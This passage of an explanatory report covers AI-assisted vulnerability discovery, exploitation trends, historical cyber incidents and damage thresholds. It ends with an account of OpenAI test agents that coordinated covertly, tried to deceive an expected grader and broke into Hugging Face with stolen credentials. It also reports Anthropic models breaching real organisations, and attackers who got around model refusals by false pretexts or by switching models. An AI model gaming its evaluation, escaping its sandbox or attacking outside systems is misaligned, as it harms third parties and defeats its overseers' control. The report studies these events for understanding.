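Volunteers who receive reports in bulk have done much worse. Across the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 per cent for programmes that selected their reports more carefully. Similarly, maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had checked first, but only 5 per cent of those Anthropic sent directly. The programmes differ in their targets and in how long maintainers have had to respond, so the checking may not explain the whole difference. AI is not the only cause of low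 fix rates, because the 26 per cent figure comes from an automated Linux testing tool and covers 2019 to 2023.

Companies that use software also struggle to keep up. Three in four security teams surveyed by the security company ProjectDiscovery said their backlog of findings had grown over the past year, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026). Nearly half of the teams at large organisations closed or postponed findings without fully checking them. Among all the teams that did this, 57 per cent said that at least three quarters of the findings they did check were real. ProjectDiscovery sells tools for this problem, but the teams had little reason to invent an answer that made them look bad.

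### The attack data that stop in July

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists a flaw as exploited once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing. The median was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, which is the best evidence that AI had not made attackers faster.

But the series stops with flaws published in mid-July 2026, because the researchers needed more than three months to see what happened to each one. By then the surge had hardly begun. New CVE records rose from 4,302 in January, only slightly above the monthly average for 2025, to 16,949 in October. The series therefore doesn't cover attacks on the flaws published during the busiest months.

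It also leaves out slow attacks, because it includes only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. Heaton (2026) reports in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* that the median gap across the entire list is 242 days, and that 45 per cent of the flaws took more than a year. According to Clubic, VulnCheck found that the median for its own, longer list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the median would also fall if they turned to newer flaws because there were so many more of them.

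Attackers had already sped up before language models were finding flaws in real software. According to the security company Mandiant, the first attack that anyone observed came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, but by 2023 the average gap was only five days.

The data on how many flaws people exploit are more recent than the data on how fast they exploit them. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the flaws that CISA added to its list up to 27 November. From January to July, the agency added 172, compared with 152 in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November, which the earlier series misses, it added 152, more than double the 72 it added in the same period of 2025.

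This is a small company's count of a public list. The list records flaws rather than attacks or victims, so a flaw used against 10,000 companies counts the same as a flaw used against one. CISA may also have become quicker at adding entries. The number of flaws that CISA linked to ransomware didn't rise, with 28 in 2026 and 29 in the same part of 2025.

VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded about 17,000 attempts to steal passwords and other credentials in July and 99,000 in October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). Attackers used a single flaw in a web development tool for 68,000 of October's attempts, so a few people with one exploit may account for much of the increase. That flaw's CVE record dates from 2025, so these attempts didn't require a new discovery.

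### The PHP flaws and "Black October"

The hardest test so far came in October. PHP runs on the servers behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that researchers had suspected since 2004 that attackers might be able to exploit a weakness in how PHP handles memory, but nobody had built a working attack. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif built one with help from its own experts and OpenAI's models. OpenAI and the Google-owned firm Wiz later found the flaws independently.

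Defenders thus had a lead of about 11 weeks before PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October, but details leaked before the patch was ready. One of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. The first reported attempt after the announcement came within 19 minutes. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and soon millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

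Very few of those attempts are known to have succeeded. As of 24 October, the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. Two days later, the firm Dream Research reported that an attacker had combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux to take complete control of 24 firewalls whose management pages run on PHP, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Dream Research saw signs of AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. More cases may appear, as confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

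The flaws were hard to use because the layout of a server's memory depends on its version of PHP and the software around it. An exploit that works on one server usually fails on the next, so an attacker has to adapt it. When Hacktron, a security firm, tested AI models on this task, the best closed models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried did not succeed.

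Defenders used other measures besides the patch. Cloudflare began blocking the attack for its customers, including those on its free plan, about nine hours before the public announcement. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. This protected the services but left people unable to use them, as some attacks would have done.

Patching cut the number of exposed machines by about 67 per cent in the first week, according to Wiz, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Some servers run versions of PHP so old that they may never get a suitable patch, and O'Reilly expects attackers to target those servers for a long time.

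Security workers called the month "Black October" because PHP was only one of several emergencies. Big Technology describes them as exhausted by flaws that arrived faster than many could patch them. Another emergency involved Plex, a program for running a home media server. Its maker had fixed four flaws in early August, but many owners hadn't installed the update. A researcher published a description of the attack on 16 October, and by the next day attackers were using it to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Finding and fixing the flaws first gave Plex users more than ten weeks to protect themselves, but didn't help those who hadn't updated.

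Even organisations that tried to patch could make mistakes. The developers of Alpine Linux, an operating system, installed the wrong version of an update to GitLab, the program that hosts their code, shortly before attackers targeted it. Their second attempt left a related flaw in place because the fix was in a component they had obtained elsewhere. They found no evidence that the attackers got in, but they rebuilt the system because they couldn't be sure.

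### Did defenders cope, or were attackers late?

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks didn't speed up along with discoveries. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet have been using AI on a large scale, or may have been using it in ways that the public lists don't record.

The first explanation has some support. Software makers fixed far more flaws in their own products without slowing down, and Chrome fixed flaws reported by AI faster than those in other reports. In October, the number of machines exposed to the PHP flaws fell by two thirds in a week. But the growing backlogs and the flaws that were reported in bulk and never fixed suggest that only some defenders coped, mainly those with money, staff and a way to deliver updates automatically.

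The second explanation fits the timing better. If attackers were merely late, the number of exploited flaws should have risen some months after the number of discoveries did. CISA's list did grow faster from August, by about 39 flaws a month, compared with about 25 a month from January to July. The best open-weight models also became much more capable around then, but so many other things changed in 2026 that the timing is weak evidence.

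Attackers may also have had no need for new flaws. Talos argues that they need only enough working exploits to reach their targets, and can reuse them. More than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier.

Much of the later rise may instead reflect growth in the number of published flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of published flaws and that this share has been stable. If the share stays the same while the number of published flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, even if attackers are no more skilled. Defenders would still be worse off, with twice as many emergencies to deal with and a list twice as long to search for them.

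The evidence up to November therefore doesn't support the claim that AI has given attackers a decisive advantage, but the reassuring evidence is also the oldest. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, although criminals have certainly used them. The same measurements for flaws published between August and October are due in early 2027 and will be much more informative.

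### What restricting a model achieves

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Critics can fairly say that this only delays attackers, since open-weight models gain similar abilities within months, but the delay is still enough for defenders if they can finish their repairs in that time.

Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview roughly 120 days before the release of GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched it at browser exploits. If a partner had reported a flaw to another company on the first day, a patch would have arrived one to 24 days before that release at the Zero Day Initiative's usual pace of 96 to 119 days. That might be enough time to update office computers, but such a head start can be almost worthless for firewalls that go unpatched for a year. If the flaw had been fixed as quickly as Chrome fixes those reported by AI, about three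 months would have remained to install the patch, and browsers usually update themselves.

The delay may be longer for the hardest work, since the open models that Hacktron tested couldn't adapt the PHP exploit. But restricting one model doesn't stop people without access to it from finding flaws. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who found the PHP flaws used models that Google and OpenAI had already released. Finding flaws is clearly no longer limited to a few experts. The number of different people and groups credited in CVE records rose from 3,987 to 10,326 in a year, and 70 per cent of the credits went to first-time finders, though Lbath and colleagues can't tell how many of them used AI.

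Limits on who can use a model can also fail. Help Net Security reports that since May, VulnCheck has recorded 1,756 attempts to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models, most often OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A criminal with a stolen key can use a model under somebody else's name. These attempts are few compared with other credential theft, and a key to a public model doesn't give access to a restricted one. Companies also check the identity of people who want the most capable models, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this reduces misuse.

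The complaint that restricting access to a model favours chosen firms is partly right. A partner can search its own private code with the best model available, while a small maker of video recorders has to use a weaker one and may, a few months later, face attackers with a model comparable to the partner's. A security company with early access could also find flaws for its customers that a rival without it would miss. But when Microsoft repairs Windows, every hospital and shop that installs the update benefits, so choosing firms whose software is widely used also protects many people who have no access to the model.

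Open-source maintainers outside the programme are in the worst position. They receive reports from a model they may not be able to use, and have to write and test the patches themselves. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders pay for review and patches rather than for finding more flaws. If a company uses its head start to find flaws that nobody repairs, those flaws will still be there when attackers get a model that can find them.

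## How much damage mass exploitation could do

The misuse argument holds only if the break-ins together cause harm above a stated threshold. California's law, for example, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or a billion dollars, and OpenAI's framework sets it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Over the past four decades, software incidents have passed California's dollar threshold at least twice, but none is known to have come close to OpenAI's.

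### Four incidents and what they cost

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. It got in through flaws in common programs and by guessing passwords. Morris programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on machines that seemed to have it already, so that administrators couldn't block it by running a fake copy. That rate was far too high, and copies accumulated until the machines stopped working.

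WannaCry, a worm that spread in May 2017, locked people's files and demanded payment. It used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it, including parts of Britain's National Health Service. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, largely stopped the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

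NotPetya followed in June, entering Ukraine through an update to a local accounting program. The American and British governments blamed Russia's armed forces for the attack. The malware scrambled data beyond recovery and soon reached companies far outside Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

The fourth incident was an accident rather than an attack. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded their planes and hospital technology stopped working, according to LiFO's *Η αποτυχία της CrowdStrike και το μαζικό «μπλακ άουτ»*, a Greek article on the failure. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines often needed repair by hand.

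| Incident | Estimated loss | Who made the estimate | Deaths firmly linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | $100,000 to $10 million | An estimate published by the US Government Accountability Office | None |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to $4 billion | Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk | None |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | The White House | None |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, an insurer of cloud failures | None |

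These estimates are rough, and they don't all measure the same thing. Parametrix counted only direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Cyence gave an upper estimate within days of the attack. Even large errors would not change the comparison much, because NotPetya, the most expensive of the four, would have had to cost 20 times as much to reach 200 billion dollars.

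Deaths from cyberattacks are harder to count than financial losses, because a patient who dies after a delayed operation might have died anyway. WannaCry led the NHS to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths in hospital records, but called mortality a crude measure of harm to patients.

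The best evidence of deaths comes from attacks on single hospitals with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals before and during such attacks. It estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the government insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That total, spread over many attacks, is close to the threshold that California's law sets for a single incident. In 2025, a London hospital trust acknowledged that a blood test delayed by a ransomware attack on the laboratory company Synnovis had contributed to a patient's death.

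### An insurer's worst case

No past incident came near the higher thresholds, so estimates of such a disaster have to come from models. In October 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. Businesses around the world can't pay or get paid, and trade suffers for years. They estimated the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity.

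That loss would be well above every monetary threshold mentioned so far and about ten times the damage Amodei warned of, but less than one per cent of what the world economy would produce in those five years. It also includes lost economic growth, so it isn't directly comparable with the repair bills and lost sales from NotPetya. Above all, the model estimates what would follow if the attack succeeded, and doesn't show that anyone could keep a payments system down for long enough to do that much damage.

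An older Lloyd's scenario, *Business Blackout* (2015), is more relevant to deaths. In it, attackers infect the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States and damage 50 generators, leaving 93 million people without electricity. Lloyd's put the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. It expected more people to die as health and safety systems failed, but did not estimate how many.

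### Why predictions of digital disaster have failed

The US Congress heard warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, used a similar phrase in 2012. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared such predictions with real blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing of cities. He found that people seldom panicked and that they repaired or worked around broken systems faster than planners had expected.

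The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyberattack on record counted as an act of war, because none had been violent, served as a means to an end and pursued a political goal all at once. What people called cyber war was in his view sabotage, espionage or subversion. His argument doesn't limit how much damage a cyberattack could do, since a criminal could accidentally cause 300 billion dollars' worth without committing an act of war.

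Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why cyber operations tend to disappoint the attacker. Attackers want speed, heavy damage and control over the result, but Maschmeyer argues that more of one usually means less of the others. His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers, but staff restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment manually. NotPetya did far more damage, but its makers lost control of it, and it also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

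The long run of failed predictions is only partly reassuring. If a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars had a 7.5 per cent chance of happening in each of the 38 years since the Morris worm, the world would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of escaping one, so the true risk was probably lower. But if the yearly risk was 2 per cent, the chance of escaping was 46 per cent, and the lack of a disaster is unsurprising. A 2 per cent yearly chance of losing 200 billion dollars is still a serious risk. The early years are also weak evidence, because too little of the economy depended on the internet in 1988 for an attack on it to cost so much.

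Lawson's and Maschmeyer's explanations are therefore more useful than the track record, because they give reasons to expect future attacks to fall short as well. Those reasons hold only while attackers face the same difficulties as before.

### Whether a shortage of skill kept people safe

Those who expect AI to change this reply that very few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause a disaster. Intelligence agencies had the skill but mostly wanted secrets and feared retaliation, while angry amateurs couldn't write the exploit. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, says in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) that someone who doesn't know how to break into a network can now have AI write the code.

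A made-up example shows how much the number of capable groups could matter. If 100 groups have the skill for a devastating attack, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of wanting to carry one out, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one wants to. If AI gives 5,000 groups the skill and each is as likely as before to want to attack, the chance is over 99 per cent. The calculation assumes that attackers lack only skill at exploitation, which Maschmeyer would dispute.

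Inglis sits on the board of Semperis, the security company whose survey gave the article its headline. The survey polled 1,200 security and IT professionals, and 84 per cent of the ransomware victims among them reported that the attackers had used AI. Victims often can't know this, and "used AI" could mean anything from writing a convincing email to running the whole attack. Inglis also observes that criminals still mainly want money. A gang that lives on ransoms has little reason to destroy a country's economy.

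Some attackers do want to destroy things, and in autumn 2026 they needed very little skill to do it. On 12 October, a supermarket manager in Normandy found his freezers heating at 40 degrees Celsius. Someone had accessed internet-connected refrigeration controllers in about 700 French stores and triggered long defrost cycles, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Danfoss, one of the manufacturers, said most of its compromised devices were obsolete models that no longer got updates.

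The manager's equipment was running again later that day, but he threw out 3,000 euros' worth of food. If all 700 stores lost the same amount, the total would be about 2.1 million euros, less than 0.25% of California's billion dollars. Larger stores probably lost more, and the figure leaves out lost sales, but an attack on hundreds of shops at once can still be far from catastrophic.

A second wave in early November reached the cold rooms of three French blood banks. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026) describes how the attackers went through a refrigeration supplier to set the temperature thresholds dangerously high. The blood service's own alarms detected the change, and staff moved the blood before any spoiled. In the days before the attack, one security firm had seen someone trying factory-default passwords on Danfoss controllers.

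Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* (2026) attributes the attacks to poor basic security rather than AI. It also reports that two Russia-aligned groups claimed responsibility in posts they have since deleted, but nobody has confirmed who carried out the attacks. So at least some people want to damage the equipment that food and medicine depend on, and a lack of skill didn't stop them. Alarms and the staff who responded to them limited the harm.

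### What criminals and spies have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's account, the hackers told the model it was running legitimate security tests, and it then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution unfounded.

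Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) reports that only a few of the infiltration attempts succeeded, although according to its subheading the model infiltrated 30 organisations. The public evidence shows stolen data and no destruction. But espionage can do harm that never becomes public, so this evidence is a poor guide to how much damage the attack did.

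Targets have also been confused with victims in the attacks on Latin American banks. In October 2026, the security company Straiker described a criminal group, CyberCartel, that had aimed AI agents at more than 400 financial organisations. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* warns that this is the number of targets, not confirmed breaches. Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026).

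Straiker reported that the agents had entered some bank accounts, but DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* (2026) points out that Straiker didn't say how many firms were breached or how much money was taken. According to the article, if Claude declined a request, the system passed it to Kimi, and if Kimi also declined, the system ran attack code that the group had written beforehand. CyberCartel has operated since at least 2012, so in this case AI helped already experienced criminals do more.

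In the South Korean attacks, someone stole personal data from a string of banks and lenders between late September and early October 2026. The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) gives the regulator's tally of the damage as of 14 October. The stolen data included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but the article reports no evidence that the attacker got account or card numbers. Some banks later revised their figures. KB Kookmin Bank raised its count from 119 customers to 2,210, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026).

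The suspect in the South Korean bank hacks may be a single 26-year-old in southern China. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found what appear to be his personal details in a session where he had asked Claude to write him a CV. He had also asked it where people sell stolen Korean data. His main tool was Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) adds that he ran Artex mostly on an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

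One person thus seems to have stolen data from many institutions within weeks, which supports the view that AI multiplies what an attacker can do. The banks' weak security made this easier. The regulator found deficiencies such as missing patches at 130 of the 555 financial firms it reviewed. Three large banks took about 15 to 68 hours to notice the intrusions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*.

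Stolen loan records can help a scammer pose as the victim's bank, so the full cost may take months to appear. But for 100,000 stolen records to cost a billion dollars, the average loss per record would have to be 10,000 dollars.

A less publicised campaign comes closer to that sum. The security company Gambit Security reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents against up to 100 organisations in five days in September, spending about 8,000 dollars. Sada El-Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة*, an Arabic report on the research, mentions access to at least 30 websites and to data from more than 600,000 credit cards. An average loss of about 1,700 dollars per card would add up to a billion dollars. However, banks can cancel stolen cards, and Gambit's figures cover the data the hacker could access rather than the money he stole.

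Big Technology, which expects an AI-driven disaster, concedes that the hacks so far haven't brought down "a cornerstone institution". No one has shown that any of these four campaigns caused a death, or a loss near the lowest threshold. But the campaigns do show that attackers now need few resources to target dozens of organisations.

### The November outages

Several important systems failed in November 2026, and AI got some of the blame. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide on the 12th. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. On the 16th, payments slowed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Posts predicting a global cyberattack on 17 November spread at the same time, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November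 17* (2026). Apple's services also failed on the 17th.

Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Fox News on the 16th that he was 98 per cent certain the recent US outages weren't caused by a cyberattack. But he passed on a theory from an unnamed technology expert that "SI", or super intelligence, was writing and correcting its own code, and that the changes were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence and named no AI program. The term may have been less alarming than it sounds, because President Trump had ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) explains.

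The investigators found ordinary faults. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect that entered the software of its gateway servers, which pass on customers' requests, in July. About 14 per cent of the servers' capacity was already offline for another reason, so each remaining server was carrying about 16 per cent more than usual before a routine change sent them extra traffic. As servers stopped responding, their work moved to the others and overloaded those as well. At the worst point more than 80 per cent were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

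The trouble at the FAA began with work on a router in Arkansas. Old equipment received around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said he had "zero evidence" of anything related to AI. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware. These explanations could change, because Microsoft's findings are preliminary and the FAA had not yet established why the router caused an overload. On present evidence, Mullin's theory was wrong and the run of failures within a week was a coincidence.

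The failures still help us judge how much damage an attack might do. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on the day of the ground stop, and the transport secretary put the cost in the billions of dollars, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). If he is right, a fault in one network cost more than the sum in California's law. Yet all roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Controllers kept some radio and radar channels, and they could shut down safely by letting planes land and stopping others from taking off.

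### From costly disruption to mass harm

Hospitals cannot stop work as safely. If their computers fail, doctors lose access to records of test results, allergies and medicines, and go back to paper. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* explains that paper procedures are meant to last for hours, not weeks. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) reports that more than 65 cyberattacks disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, and that five of the resulting outages lasted over a month.

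McGlave and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die in hospital, and about 4 in 100 if ransomware strikes during their stay. At roughly one extra death per 100 patients, an attack would have to hit hospitals holding 5,000 such patients to kill 50 people, which might mean ten large hospitals, and hospitals holding 200,000 to kill 2,000.

That estimate could be too low if many hospitals fail at once. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere when one hospital loses its systems, but they would have nowhere nearby to go if every hospital in the region ran the same vulnerable software and lost it on the same night. The Microsoft outage was a mild version of this. On the same day, hundreds of NHS hospitals and surgeries could not confirm appointments or see patient information.

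Losing electricity is worse because so much else needs it, including water pumps, heating and phone networks. During a freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid failed for several days without any attack, and the state's health department counted 246 deaths linked to the storm. Some of those people died directly from the cold, but a long blackout in bad weather could clearly pass the 50-death threshold. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, named electricity switching, dams and waterworks sluice gates among possible targets, according to TechRadar's *Hackers target French blood banks in latest freezer attack* (2026).

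AI makes some steps towards such harm easier. It can find flaws in software that thousands of organisations share, and agents can work on many networks at once, which used to take a large team. This could ease part of Maschmeyer's trilemma, since an attacker who can prepare a hundred intrusions in a week gives up less speed for the same damage. AI doesn't obviously help with control. An attack that spreads quickly by itself may hit the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did. That risk would deter most governments, but not an attacker who doesn't care about harm at home.

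Even if attackers use AI to hack a plant's controller, a valve that opens by itself under pressure will still work, and so will an alarm that isn't connected to that controller. Engineers can also still close switches by hand, provided that the utility employs people who know how. To make a blackout last for weeks, attackers would have to destroy equipment rather than just turn it off. That would be far more dangerous than the attacks on Ukraine's grid, because replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, but it also requires detailed knowledge of each plant. An AI agent could gather some of that knowledge once inside the plant's systems. Mythos Preview has already completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, though the simulation lacked the safety equipment and staff of a real plant.

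Recovery also depends on what the attackers leave intact. NotPetya wiped all but one copy of the directory Maersk needed to rebuild its network, as Andy Greenberg (2018) recounts in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*. The last copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the attack. Ransomware gangs now look for backups and destroy them before they encrypt any files, and AI agents could do the same in many companies at once.

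## AI agents that attacked systems without being told to

People chose the victims in the spying and criminal campaigns described so far, but the loss-of-control argument depends on the claim that AI agents take unauthorised actions.

An agent can look out of control while following its instructions. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, a Romanian report, describes an agent running on a DeepSeek model that the non-profit Malbear Labs discovered. The agent broke into a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated firms, and awarded itself points for each success. Its operator mostly left it alone, and some of the operator's messages just told it to continue. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said that the agent had not gone rogue, because the operator had set its objectives and written the points game into its instructions.

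The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also had instructions to hack something, but it wasn't Hugging Face.

### The task OpenAI set

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit, then prove it succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the case. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other route would count as failure.

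On 7 and 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. It had switched off the safeguards that block such work in its public products so it could measure the models' full skill. About 95 per cent of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

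Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

### From a request for help to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, one agent wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts, that its task was impossible. It had worked out that other agents used the same internal software store and that it could leave text there for them, so it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

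The agents soon found a way to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the grader they expected. One agent directed much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

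They turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other attempts at such tests, and these could show how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next day an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands there. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

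According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, adds that the agents accessed four other public services. The systems they exploited included a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

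The attack ended a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but haven't identified it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some found that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, and one posted a note to tell the others.

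### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an OpenAI alarm went off because agents were attacking the company's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says this is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

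That was on 20 July, nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's server and 12 days after agents in these tests first reached the open internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings before the breach. Agents began leaving one another notes in the software store in May, and an internal team noticed some of them late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded the store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security incidents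 did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

After 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and cut off its research systems' internet access. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

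### The harm, and how much worse it could have been

Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents read private data belonging to some of Hugging Face's users, but nobody has reported a death or a loss close to the lowest threshold for a catastrophe.

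Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it could have. One agent noted that a key it held would let it restart or delete machines running Hugging Face's service. It held back because of the ethical risk, though it went on using other stolen credentials. Hugging Face was lucky that destroying its systems would not have helped the agents with their tests.

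### Other developers and other victims

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had such cases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

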